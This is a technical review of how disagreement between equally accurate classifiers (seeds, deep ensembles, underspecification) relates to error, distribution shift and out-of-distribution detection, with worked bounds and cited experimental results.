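# Disagreement among equally accurate models as a signal of distribution shift

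## What disagreement between models can and cannot prove

Two classifiers for the same task disagree on an input when they assign different labels to it. The disagreement rate is the share of inputs on which this happens, and the agreement rate is one minus that share. Computing either rate requires only the two models' predictions, not the correct labels, so machine-learning researchers use disagreement to flag unfamiliar inputs, estimate a model's accuracy on a new kind of data, bound its error and raise alarms about deployed systems. All of these uses are weakened when models share a fault, because the models then agree on the inputs where it causes errors.

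### Distribution shift and missing labels

Developers usually test a classifier on in-distribution (ID) data, which come from the same distribution as its training data. Its accuracy is the share of test examples it labels correctly, and its error rate is the share it labels incorrectly. If the test set is large enough, test accuracy is a good forecast of accuracy on further ID data. It is not guaranteed to hold on out-of-distribution (OOD) data, which come from a different distribution. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) gives the examples of a self-driving car that enters a new city and a model that is trained on one hospital's patients and then used at another hospital.

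A distribution shift is the move from one distribution to the other. In a covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct label for each input stays the same, as when a clinic buys a new camera and its retina photographs look different but call for the same diagnoses. In a concept shift, the correct label for the same input changes, as when a user starts to want newsletters she used to mark as spam.

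Labels usually become scarce once a model is in use. Someone has to read the scan or wait for the patient's outcome, and doing so for every input would defeat the purpose of having a classifier. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, add that labelling is most expensive when the new distribution keeps changing, because existing labels then describe outdated data. Unlabelled inputs accumulate at no cost.

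### Equal test scores, different models

Comparing models with the same test score can be informative because such models are not interchangeable. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) gave an early demonstration of this in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, a pretrained language model, on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labeled by whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the initial weights of the small classifier on top and the order of the training examples.

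On held-out MNLI data, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on HANS, a test set designed to show whether models rely on shallow cues such as word overlap. One of its categories swaps subject and object, so "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not entail "the lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on that category ranged from 0% to 66%, with a mean of 19%, while random guessing would score 50%.

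D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) gave this phenomenon its usual name, underspecification, in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training pipeline underspecified if it could return many different predictors with similar error on the training distribution. Their simplest example is an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate equal to the transmission rate minus the recovery rate. Early case counts determine this difference but not the two rates themselves, so many pairs of rates fit the data equally well, yet the peaks extrapolated from them differ by orders of magnitude.

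The same study trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, with different random seeds, and fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger model, from a single pretrained checkpoint. On ImageNet, the benchmark they were trained on, the ResNet copies averaged 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, the mean fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's rank on ImageNet barely predicted its rank on the corrupted images.

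D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this failure from an older and more familiar one, in which a model learns a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in general. They cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. Because the ink predicted the label in the training data, a model that minimises training error should use it, and every copy would be expected to fail in the same way once the ink is gone. Comparing copies exposes underspecification because the copies differ, but it doesn't expose a shortcut that they all use.

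Later work confirmed the effect but also found a case where it was small. *BERTs of a feather* left open whether its 100 runs were noisy versions of one solution. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues found that runs that handle word overlap well and runs that fail on it lie in separate basins of the loss landscape, which suggests two distinct solutions. But *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of real-world shifts, found little sign of the effect. When two datasets with small OOD test groups are excluded, accuracy varied across runs by 2.6 points on OOD data and 2.0 points on ID data. This may be because the benchmark's training sets draw on several domains and it supplies OOD data for choosing among models.

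In *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, Wenzel, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues (2022) ran the broadest check, fine-tuning more than 31,000 image networks and comparing in-distribution (ID) with out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy on 172 pairs of datasets. On some pairs, OOD accuracy rose with ID accuracy along a clear line. On others, networks with nearly identical ID accuracy varied widely in OOD accuracy, as underspecification predicts. On the remaining pairs, either no network transferred to the OOD data or the two accuracies had no visible relation. Underspecification therefore seems to depend on the combination of training data and shift, and anyone facing a new shift does not know in advance which pattern applies.

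The random seed appears to matter less as language models trained from scratch get larger, though the experiments used models that are small by current standards. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein (2025) compared 50 pretraining runs at five sizes up to 410 million parameters and found highly consistent training dynamics, apart from a few outlier runs. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) measured how much word predictions differ between models trained from different seeds. Only the larger models' predictions converged again late in training. Fine-tuning can reintroduce differences between seeds. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports a one-billion-parameter Llama model whose harmfulness score on a safety benchmark was 0.73 or 0.82 depending on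 the seed.

### The identity behind the bound

The link between disagreement and error is a matter of counting. Take a task with two possible labels and two models with error rates e1 and e2. When both models are right they agree. When both are wrong they also agree, since there is only one wrong label to give. They disagree exactly when one is right and the other wrong. The first model is alone in its error on e1 − P(both wrong) of the inputs and the second on e2 − P(both wrong), so

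disagreement = e1 + e2 − 2 × P(both wrong).

With more than two labels, both models can be wrong and still disagree, by choosing different wrong labels. These inputs make up P(both wrong) − P(both wrong with the same label), and adding them gives

disagreement = e1 + e2 − P(both wrong) − P(both wrong with the same label).

An input that two models get wrong with the same wrong answer is a shared error. (With two labels every joint mistake is a shared error, and the second formula reduces to the first.)

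Neither subtracted term can be negative, so e1 + e2 is at least as large as the disagreement rate. The average error of the two models is therefore at least half their disagreement rate. This proof needs no assumption about the models or the shift, because two different answers to a question with one correct answer cannot both be right. If two diagnostic models disagree on 40% of the patients at a new hospital, we can conclude that their average error there is at least 20% without knowing any patient's true diagnosis. We can't tell from the disagreement rate which model is at fault. Both could err on 20% of patients, or one could err on 40% and the other on none.

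Low disagreement does not prove that error is low. Suppose two models for a two-label task each err on 30% of shifted inputs, including 28% that both get wrong. Each is wrong alone on 2% of inputs, so they disagree on 4%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on only 9% of inputs and they would disagree on 42%. Without labels, an observer can conclude from the 4% disagreement that the average error is at least 2%, but it could be as high as 98%, because the models might be wrong on every input where they agree.

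McCoy and colleagues' data contain a real case close to that extreme. In one HANS category the first sentence is passive, as in "the senators were helped by the managers", which does not entail "the senators helped the managers". All 100 copies of BERT scored between 0% and 4% on this category, with a mean of 1%. Two models that are almost always wrong on a two-label task almost always agree, so pairs of copies can disagree on no more than about 3% of these sentences on average.

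If one model's error rate is known, its rate of disagreement with a second model limits how high the second's error rate can be. When either model errs, the other errs too or disagrees with it, so their error rates cannot differ by more than their disagreement rate. If an auditor knows from labelled data that one model errs on 5% of the new inputs, and a second model disagrees with it on 4%, then the second errs on at most 9%. After deployment, however, the auditor usually doesn't know the first model's error rate on the new inputs.

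D'Amour and colleagues measured both error and pairwise disagreement for their image models, which gives an idea of how loose the lower bound is in practice. Their OOD test, ObjectNet, shows everyday objects in unusual settings. The last two columns are calculated from the others. When a model's error rate is higher than its rate of disagreement with its partner, both models must have given the same wrong label on a share of inputs at least as large as the difference between the two rates.

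| Models and test set | Average error | Disagreement between pairs | Average error that disagreement proves | Minimum shared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 24.1% | 16.0% | 8.0% | 8.1% |
| ResNet-50, ObjectNet | 74.1% | 50.9% | 25.5% | 23.2% |
| BiT, ImageNet | 13.8% | 6.4% | 3.2% | 7.4% |
| BiT, ObjectNet | 48.0% | 25.3% | 12.7% | 22.7% |

Disagreement rose steeply on the unfamiliar images, so it signaled the shift. The lower bound it gave on error was about a third of the true error for ResNet-50 and about a quarter for BiT. BiT is much more accurate than ResNet-50, yet the share of ObjectNet images on which two copies of it must make the same mistake is nearly as large.

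### Why every estimate needs an assumption

Garg and colleagues proved that, in general, no cleverer use of the unlabelled data can close the gap between the lower bound and the truth. Even if an analyst has complete knowledge of the labelled training distribution and of the inputs in the new one, the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier on the new distribution is identifiable only if some assumption about the shift, together with that knowledge, determines how the new inputs relate to their labels. An analyst who knew that relation could build the best possible classifier, so estimating accuracy is as hard as building that classifier.

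An invented example with two clinics shows the same thing as their pair of bell curves. At the first clinic, half of the patients have a disease. A blood marker is present in 90% of the ill and 30% of the healthy, so a classifier that diagnoses everyone with the marker errs on 20% of patients. At the second clinic, 84% of patients carry the marker. The disease may be more common there, affecting 90% of patients, while the marker is as frequent among the ill and among the healthy as before. This is label shift, and the classifier's error falls to 12%. Alternatively, more people may carry the marker while the probability of disease stays at 75% for carriers and 12.5% for non-carriers. This is covariate shift, and the error rises to 23%. The unlabelled data are the same in both cases, and two classifiers that both follow the marker agree on every patient in each.

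The result leaves room for assumptions about the shift, the classifiers, or both. Germain, Habrard and colleagues (2015), in *A New PAC-Bayesian Perspective on Domain Adaptation*, show where the assumption enters. They write the two-label identity for a whole population of classifiers, in which average error equals half the average disagreement plus the joint error, the chance that two members of the population are both wrong. Unlabelled data from the new distribution are enough to estimate the disagreement but not the joint error. They replace the joint error with its value on the training distribution, multiplied (in the simplest version of their bound) by the largest factor by which any labelled example becomes more common after the shift, and add a worst-case allowance for inputs unlike any in training.

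Suppose two classifiers are each wrong on 5% of familiar inputs, no labelled example becomes more than three times as common in the new data, and nothing there falls outside the range of the training data. If the classifiers disagree on 4% of the new inputs, their average error on the new data is at most 17%, which is half the disagreement rate (2%) plus three times the familiar error rate (15%). Most of that bound comes from the factor of three, which unlabelled data alone cannot confirm because it concerns inputs together with their labels.

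A cruder assumption is that the ratio of error to disagreement is the same on new data as on familiar data. This works fairly well for the image models. The ImageNet ratios predict an ObjectNet error of 77% for ResNet-50 and 55% for BiT, and the true errors are 74% and 48%. The assumption fails on the passive sentences in HANS. The BERT copies err on about 16% of MNLI examples and disagree on 6.9%, so a disagreement of 3% or less on the passive sentences would suggest an error below 7%, but the true error is 99%. The models' predictions alone do not show whether the assumption holds.

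The published methods infer error from disagreement more carefully, and each uses a different assumption in place of the missing labels. One equates disagreement with error if the ensemble (several models for the same task, whose predictions are averaged or compared) is calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Baek and colleagues rely on the finding that, where neural networks' ID and OOD accuracy lie on a line, their agreement tends to lie on nearly the same line. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, treat error as disagreement between a model and the true labelling. They train a critic, a second model that agrees with the first on familiar data and disagrees with it as much as possible on new data. They assume that the first model's disagreement with the critic rises at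 least as much from familiar to new data as its disagreement with the true labelling does. They also point out that anyone who trusts an estimator because it did well in past experiments is assuming, usually without saying so, that whatever made it work will hold for the next shift.

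## Ensemble disagreement as a measure of uncertainty about a single input

A disagreement rate describes a set of inputs, but people who act on a classifier's output often need to judge a single input. A radiologist, for example, wants to know whether the diagnosis for one scan needs a second opinion. If she compares two models' labels, she learns only whether they match. The models' predicted probabilities give her a graded measure of uncertainty and let her distinguish models that are all unsure from models that contradict one another.

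### How a deep ensemble works

A neural network classifier normally outputs a probability for every label and predicts the most probable one. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed a simple way to improve those probabilities:

1. Choose a training loss that is lowest, on average, when the network outputs the true probabilities. The standard cross-entropy loss already has this property.
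2. Train several networks (five by default) on the same full training set. Each starts from different random weights and goes through the examples in a different order.
3. Run a new input through all the networks and average their probabilities.

They also tried adding slightly altered training inputs, chosen to raise the loss, but this mattered less as the ensemble grew.

Many older ensembles, such as those built from decision trees, trained each member on a random resample of the data, which contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that resampling made neural networks worse, and that random starting weights and the random order of the training examples already made the members different enough. On ImageNet, averaging five networks cut the error rate from 22.2% to 19.1%, and averaging ten lowered it only slightly more, to 18.7%.

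In one experiment, an ensemble of networks was trained on images of handwritten digits and then shown images of letters. No digit is a correct answer for a letter, so a good classifier should spread its probability over many labels. The ensemble's averaged probabilities for letters became more spread out as the number of networks rose. Monte Carlo dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a single network and averages the results, still made confident predictions for some letters.

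The ensemble members agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1. An input from outside the training distribution can resemble a training class closely enough that every network gives it the same label.

### Why separate runs reach different functions

The usual explanation for why different seeds produce different classifiers is that the loss landscape has many low regions, or basins, and training runs that start in different places can descend into different ones. Each point in the landscape is one setting of the network's weights, and its height is the training loss.

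Networks in two different basins might still be the same classifier, because reordering a network's internal units changes its weights but not its outputs. *Deep Ensembles* (Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan, 2019) therefore compared predictions as well as weights, mainly on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Snapshots from a single training run made similar predictions. Networks from separate runs reached similar accuracy but disagreed on many more images. The paper also built a curved path of low loss between two trained networks, and accuracy stayed fairly constant along it while the predictions changed.

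On unfamiliar inputs, models from separate training runs disagreed much more than models from a single run. Fort and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 networks on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, and measured how far the predictions of five models lay from their average. The divergence was 0.384 for separate runs, 0.153 for snapshots of one run, and 0.034 for the least varied of their methods for sampling weights around a single solution.

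They also varied the starting weights and the order of the data separately. Both contributed to the differences, but the starting weights contributed more. The members of an ensemble built by fine-tuning one pretrained model share most or all of their starting weights. This may partly explain why the fine-tuned BiT copies in the previous section disagreed less, relative to their error rate, than the ResNet-50 copies did. BiT is also a larger model, so the comparison does not isolate the cause. *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf, 2025) found that networks from the same basin make the same mistake more often than networks from different basins. But models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint can end up in different basins, as the BERT copies in the previous section did.

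### Separating noise from disagreement

The standard measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is, and so of how uncertain a prediction is, is entropy. For probabilities p(1), …, p(K) over K labels, it is

H(p) = − Σ p(k) log₂ p(k),

measured in bits. Entropy is 0 when one label has all the probability, 1 bit for an even split between two labels, and log₂ K for an even split among all K.

Suppose an ensemble has M members, member m outputs the probabilities p_m for some input, and p̄ is the average of these outputs. The entropy of the average then splits exactly into two parts:

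H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ H(p_m) + I.

The left side is the total uncertainty. The first term on the right is the average entropy of the individual members. The second, I, is the mutual information between the predicted label and the choice of member, or how much knowing which member made a prediction reveals about the label. It can also be written as

I = (1/M) Σ_m Σ_k p_m(k) log₂ [p_m(k) / p̄(k)],

which is the average divergence of the members from the ensemble. Apart from a constant factor, this is the quantity that Fort and colleagues measured on the house numbers. It is zero only when all members output identical probabilities.

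Researchers usually interpret the average member entropy as aleatoric uncertainty, or noise in the labels, and the mutual information as epistemic uncertainty, which more data could remove. The table gives examples with two members, two labels (A and B), and entropies in bits.

| Probability of A, member 1 | Probability of A, member 2 | Total uncertainty | Average member entropy | Mutual information | Predicted labels |
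|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 | Tied |
| 100% | 0% | 1 | 0 | 1 | Differ |
| 100% | 100% (true label is B) | 0 | 0 | 0 | Match |
| 51% | 49% | 1.00 | 1.00 | Under 0.001 | Differ |
| 99% | 55% | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.24 | Match |

In the first row, both members give each label a probability of 50%, so they do not disagree. If those probabilities are correct, more training data will not help. The second row has the same average prediction and the same total uncertainty, but all of the uncertainty comes from disagreement. At least one of those members must be wrong, and more data could show which. In the third row, both members give the same wrong label a probability of 100%, so both measures are zero.

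### What hard labels leave out

The last two rows show that comparing predicted labels can mislead. Members at 51% and 49% give different labels although their probabilities are almost identical, while members at 99% and 55% give the same label even though the first probability is near certainty and the second is close to chance.

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, make the general point. Imagine drawing two models at random from all those that a training procedure could produce. If a share q(k) of these models predicts label k for some input, the chance that the two draws give different labels is

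1 − Σ q(k)².

The formula uses only the pooled shares, so it measures the total uncertainty of the population of models. It can't separate the part due to ignorance from the part due to noise.

Some scans leave two diagnoses equally likely even for a perfect doctor. Models trained on many such scans will predict probabilities near 50%, half of them slightly above and half slightly below, so two random models will disagree on the diagnosis half the time. On a scan from an unfamiliar machine, half the models may confidently predict one diagnosis and half the other, which produces the same rate of disagreement. The mutual information between the predicted diagnosis and the choice of model is near 0 in the first case and near 1 bit in the second.

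Kirsch and Gal note that on familiar data, where epistemic uncertainty is generally low, disagreement between labels mostly reflects noise, but under a distribution shift it also reflects epistemic uncertainty. A 10% disagreement rate on new data is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the rate on familiar data. Even if the rate is higher on the new data, the new inputs could be more ambiguous rather than less familiar.

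### How well disagreement flags unfamiliar inputs

An OOD detector gives each input a score and flags it if the score exceeds a threshold. Researchers usually report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen ID input. Random scores give 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

Deep ensembles gained their reputation partly through *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019), a large benchmark of accuracy and calibration under shift. According to Fort and colleagues, it showed that ensembles tended to do better than approximate Bayesian networks (networks that estimate a distribution over their weights), particularly on shifted data. But accurate and well-calibrated averaged predictions do not show that the disagreement term is useful. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, in their test with letters, also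 used the entropy of the averaged prediction, which combines disagreement with the average uncertainty of the individual models.

Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested the two terms separately. They trained five ResNet-50 classifiers on a 200-class version of ImageNet and scored images from nine OOD datasets, including other object classes, textures, medical images and random noise. None of the images belonged to a class the models had been trained on. The table gives the average over the nine datasets and the result on iNaturalist, a set of nature photographs. The false positive rate is the share of one group that a detector misclassifies when its threshold is set to classify 95% of the other group correctly, so lower is better.

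| Score | AUROC, nine datasets | False positive rate, nine datasets | AUROC, iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of a single model | 86.0% | 62.1% | 89.6% |
| Total entropy of the ensemble | 88.2% | 58.0% | 91.1% |
| Average member entropy | 88.1% | 57.5% | 91.7% |
| Mutual information | 83.5% | 78.8% | 82.0% |
| Energy of a single model | 88.6% | 47.7% | 90.8% |
| Average energy of the members | 90.2% | 43.4% | 92.4% |

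Mutual information separated unfamiliar images from familiar ones much better than chance, but worse than the entropy of a single network. Total entropy, which is the sum of mutual information and the average entropy of the ensemble's members, separated them almost exactly as well as the average entropy alone.

Xia and Bouganis attribute this to a trade-off between the two terms. Total entropy cannot exceed log₂ K, so the higher the members' own entropy, the less room there is for mutual information. The members were individually unsure about most of the unfamiliar images, so they could not disagree strongly about them. The disagreement term performed badly because the members' own entropy already distinguished most of these images from familiar ones.

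They propose another reason why ensembles detect OOD inputs better than single networks. Different networks misjudge different images, so averaging their scores cancels some of the mistakes. If so, averaging should help any reasonable score. The last two rows of the table support this for energy, a score computed from a network's raw outputs before they become probabilities.

The exception was ImageNet-O, where mutual information did best. Its images were chosen because a ResNet makes confident predictions about them. Xia and Bouganis suggest that the ensemble members were also individually confident on these images, which made larger disagreements possible. The exception is important because a single model's confidence is least useful on inputs that produce confident mistakes. Disagreement helps with these inputs only if the members make different mistakes, which is one reason some methods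 train models to disagree on unfamiliar inputs.

A second challenge concerns shifted inputs that still belong to the known classes. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, reasoned that if disagreement carried information of its own, the members should disagree more on OOD inputs than on ID inputs about which they are individually just as uncertain. They measured disagreement by the variance of the members' probabilities and uncertainty by 1 − Σ p(k)². As with the entropies, the ensemble's uncertainty equals the variance plus the members' average uncertainty. They tested ten ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet, using newly collected test sets, images from other sources and artificially corrupted images.

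Ensemble variance was higher on OOD data than on ID data, as earlier work had found. But when Abe and colleagues compared inputs with the same average member uncertainty, they found almost no difference between the two. Every remaining gap was only a few percentage points, not statistically significant, or both. Disagreement rose under the shift because the individual members became less certain, which was already visible in their own outputs.

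The variance of an ensemble's predictions on an input equals the reduction in squared error from using their average instead of a typical member's prediction. Abe and colleagues compared an ensemble of four small networks with one larger network of similar accuracy and found that both improved on a single small network for largely the same images. They interpret disagreement as a sign that a more capable model would handle the input better, so a single larger model could offer the same benefits as an ensemble.

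The two papers measured different things on different shifts and reached compatible conclusions. Disagreement rises on unfamiliar inputs, but for these image classifiers it added little information beyond the members' probabilities. Disagreement can still be useful when those probabilities are missing. For example, a hospital with two diagnostic products that output only labels cannot compute an entropy, but it can count how often the products differ.

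### Whether mutual information measures ignorance

Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, question whether mutual information measures epistemic uncertainty at all. They argue that such a measure should be highest when the learner knows nothing, and that mutual information is not.

A coin example illustrates their argument. Suppose one observer knows that a coin has either two heads or two tails but not which, and a second considers every probability of heads from 0 to 1 equally plausible. Both would put the chance of heads on the next flip at 50%, so their total uncertainty is 1 bit. For the first observer, all of it is mutual information. For the second, the average entropy over the possible biases is about 0.72 bits, which leaves a mutual information of only 0.28 bits. Measured by mutual information, the second observer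 has less epistemic uncertainty, despite knowing less about the coin.

Wimmer and colleagues have a related objection to the other term. The average member entropy is supposed to measure noise in the labels, but it is calculated from the members' predicted probabilities, which may be wrong. It is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true noise. In Xia and Bouganis's results, members that gave spread-out probabilities to an image of an unknown class raised this term, although the image may have been clear to anyone who knew the class. A detector that ignores the term therefore loses much of the evidence that the image is unfamiliar.

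Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, defends mutual information as the expected gain in information from observing a label. One flip of a coin that is either two-headed or two-tailed reveals which it is, a gain of 1 bit, while one flip of a coin with an unknown bias gives only 0.28 bits about the bias. This is a good reason to use mutual information when choosing which inputs to label next.

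The defence seems right for that purpose but does not fully answer the objection. A radiologist deciding whether to trust a prediction wants to know how little the models have learned that applies to the scan, which is different from how much information one more label would provide. *Trust Me, I Know the Way* (Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann, 2025) suggests that contradiction and ignorance are both valid forms of epistemic uncertainty that arise in different situations, and that shortcuts in the training data tend to produce contradiction.

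The formula assumes that the members represent all the models that fit the data, but the compute needed for training usually limits an ensemble to between five and ten networks. Wimmer and colleagues point out that such a small sample will miss rarer kinds of solution, which affects the estimate of epistemic uncertainty in particular.

### How disagreement shrinks as models grow

In *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, Fellaji and Pennerath (2024) found that larger models disagreed less in much of what they tested. In theory, larger models should disagree more, because a model with more parameters can fit the same data in more ways, which gives separate training runs more room to diverge. The researchers trained ensembles of ten simple networks with two hidden layers, varying the number of units and the amount of training data. On handwritten digits, mutual information fell as the networks grew.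 On CIFAR-10 the pattern was less regular, but mutual information was low for large networks trained on few images, where theory predicts a peak. Poor training did not explain the result, since the larger networks were relatively more accurate.

On CIFAR-10 the effect could reverse the signal. Fellaji and Pennerath used mutual information to tell CIFAR-10 images from SVHN house numbers. Large networks did this well when trained on plenty of data. When trained on little data, they scored below 50%, worse than guessing, because they disagreed less on the house numbers than on the familiar photographs. Small networks trained on plenty of data failed in the same way, which Fellaji and Pennerath could not explain.

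Kirsch repeated the experiment on handwritten digits and got a milder result. As the networks became wider, mutual information again fell on both familiar digits and unfamiliar images, while accuracy stayed about the same. But the AUROC for telling digits from pictures of clothing rose slightly, so the wider networks' disagreement still ranked the unfamiliar images higher. The fall in mutual information is therefore a problem for anyone who uses a fixed threshold, because a threshold that flags unfamiliar inputs in an ensemble of narrow networks may never be reached in an ensemble of wider ones, even if the wider ones rank inputs just as well.

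Kirsch's proposed explanation starts from a case where the cause is certain. Suppose that, for some input, half of all trained networks predict label A with certainty and the other half predict B with certainty. The mutual information across these networks is 1 bit. If the networks are paired at random and each pair's averaged prediction is treated as one model, half of the pairs contain one network of each kind and output 50/50, so the mutual information between pairs falls to 0.5 bits. With groups of ten it is about 0.08 bits, because nearly every group outputs something close to 50/50. The networks disagree as much as before, but most of the disagreement is now inside the groups, where comparing the groups' outputs cannot detect it. The total uncertainty is still 1 bit, but most of it has moved from the mutual information to the average entropy of the groups' predictions.

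Kirsch confirmed the effect by dividing 24 CIFAR-10 classifiers into groups of different sizes. As the groups grew, the mutual information between them shrank and gradually got worse at flagging images of house numbers. The decline looked modest, but Kirsch judged it large enough to separate leading detection methods from simple baselines such as entropy. If so, disagreement between individual networks was worth measuring on these small images, unlike in Xia and Bouganis's ImageNet-scale results.

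Kirsch hypothesizes that a wide network behaves like such a group, because averaging over the many units in its layers may amount to averaging over many smaller networks inside it. To test this, Kirsch searched one wide digit classifier for ten different subsets of its weights that each still classified digits well. As an ensemble, these sub-networks recovered most of the mutual information of ten separately trained networks of the same width, but the entropy of the original wide network was better at detecting unfamiliar images. A similar decomposition of large pretrained image models gave mixed results, with better uncertainty estimates on some measures and worse calibration on others. Kirsch says the findings are consistent with the hypothesis but do not prove it.

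Other evidence also suggests this but does not settle the cause. In the seed comparison of language models described earlier, only the larger models' predictions converged again late in training. The larger models may find more similar solutions, which would leave less disagreement to find. Or, as Kirsch suggests, they may average their differences away internally, leaving disagreement inside each network that comparing final outputs cannot reveal.

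## When the disagreement rate equals the error rate

Without further assumptions, we can conclude only that two models' average error rate is at least half their disagreement rate. In practice, though, two networks trained for the same task tend to disagree on about as many inputs as each gets wrong, at least on data similar to their training data. When this holds, anyone can estimate the error rate by training a network twice and measuring how often the two versions disagree on unlabelled data.

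The match requires a particular overlap between the models' mistakes. In a two-label task, if both models have error rate e and share a fraction s of their errors, the identity from the first section becomes

disagreement = 2e × (1 − s).

If two binary classifiers each have error rate e, their disagreement rate is 0 when they make identical errors and 2e when they never err together. It equals e only when they share half of their errors. For example, two such diagnostic models that each misdiagnose 10% of patients disagree on 10% of patients only if they both misdiagnose the same 5%.

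With more than two labels, the disagreement rate equals the error rate only if the share of inputs that both models get wrong and the share on which they give the same wrong label add up to the error rate. For example, two image classifiers with 10% error meet this condition if both are wrong on 7% of images and give the same wrong label on 3%. Standard training does not optimize for this overlap.

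### Early uses of disagreement to estimate error

Madani, Pennock and Flake (2004), in *Co-Validation*, split a labelled dataset into random halves, trained a classifier on each half and counted how often the two differed on unlabelled data. Suppose a fraction e_x of all the classifiers that a training procedure could produce get input x wrong. In a two-label task, two random classifiers disagree on x when one is right and the other wrong, which has probability 2e_x(1 − e_x). Averaging over inputs gives

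disagreement = 2 × (average error − average of e_x²).

The average of e_x² cannot be computed from unlabelled data, but it is at least the square of the average error. If d is the disagreement rate, the average error is therefore at least (1 − √(1 − 2d))/2, which is a slightly tighter bound than d/2. For example, a disagreement rate of 32% implies an average error of at least 20%, rather than 16%. The same argument gives an upper bound, but it is 80% in this example and never below 50%.

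Madani and colleagues used the lower bound to estimate error on eight two-label tasks, such as telling baseball posts from hockey posts. When they drew the training examples at random, the estimate was too low on every task. Cross-validation, which tests a classifier on labelled examples left out of its training, was more accurate.

Disagreement on ordinary unlabelled data became a much better estimate of error than cross-validation in active learning, where the training set consists of examples that the classifier finds hard. Cross-validation overestimated the error because the examples it left out were also unusually hard. The training data and the new data already followed different distributions in this case. Madani and colleagues also warned that a procedure could have low disagreement and high error if it memorised its training data and gave one constant answer to everything else.

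In *Distributional Generalization*, Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) trained pairs of models on separate training sets of equal size until each model fitted its own set perfectly. The rate at which the two models disagreed nearly equalled their test error. This held for neural networks, decision trees and kernel support vector machines (an older type of classifier), and for many training set sizes.

For the nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the most similar training example, the disagreement rate is provably close to the error rate under one assumption. The error rate is the chance that an input's label differs from its neighbour's. The disagreement rate of two such classifiers is the chance that the input's neighbours in two separate training sets have different labels. The proof assumes that these two neighbours are statistically related in the same way as an input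 and its neighbour. The second classifier's prediction can then stand in for the true label, so the two rates are nearly equal.

Nakkiran and Bansal found that models disagreed more often than they erred on a significant share of inputs, and erred more often than they disagreed on another share. The differences cancelled only over the whole dataset. This doesn't fit a simpler explanation, in which all models get easy inputs right and guess at random on hard ones. With ten labels, a random guess is wrong 90% of the time and two random guesses differ 90% of the time, so error and disagreement would match on every input.

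### Training the same network twice

The need for separate training sets limits the practical value of this result, because anyone with a second labelled set could measure the error on it directly. *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2021) removed this requirement. *Assessing generalization of SGD via disagreement* (Jiang and Baek, 2022) summarises the method as training a network twice on the same data with different random seeds, then measuring how often the two copies disagree on unlabelled inputs. Because the copies saw the same data, one might expect them to disagree far less often than they err.

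In the main experiments, Jiang and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar small photographs in 100 classes) and the SVHN house numbers. They varied the network's width, learning rate, weight decay, batch size and use of altered training images, and trained each network until it classified every training example correctly. For each configuration they trained two copies, which differed in their starting weights, the order of the training examples, the training data (two disjoint halves), or both data and weights.

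When the copies were trained on different data, the test error was typically 0.9 to 1.0 times the disagreement rate. When they were trained on the same data and differed only in starting weights or data order, the error was typically 1.0 to 1.3 times the disagreement rate, so disagreement underestimated it by up to about a quarter. The same ranges held on CIFAR-100 and for networks trained on only 2,000 CIFAR-10 images, where error reached 50% to 60%.

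Disagreement also tracked small differences in error between configurations. The R² between the two rates, which is 1 for a perfect straight-line relation, was generally above 0.85. It fell to around 0.7 when Jiang and colleagues looked separately at networks trained with and without altered images. In one experiment, the average relative difference between disagreement and error was 11% for a single pair of networks and 3% when averaging over four pairs.

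Jiang and colleagues do not know why changing the seed works almost as well as changing the data. One idea is that copies given the same examples in different orders see different data early in training, which may largely determine the course of the run. This cannot explain why copies with the same order but different starting weights show the same effect. They think a more promising explanation is that different starting weights lead networks to rely on different predictive features.

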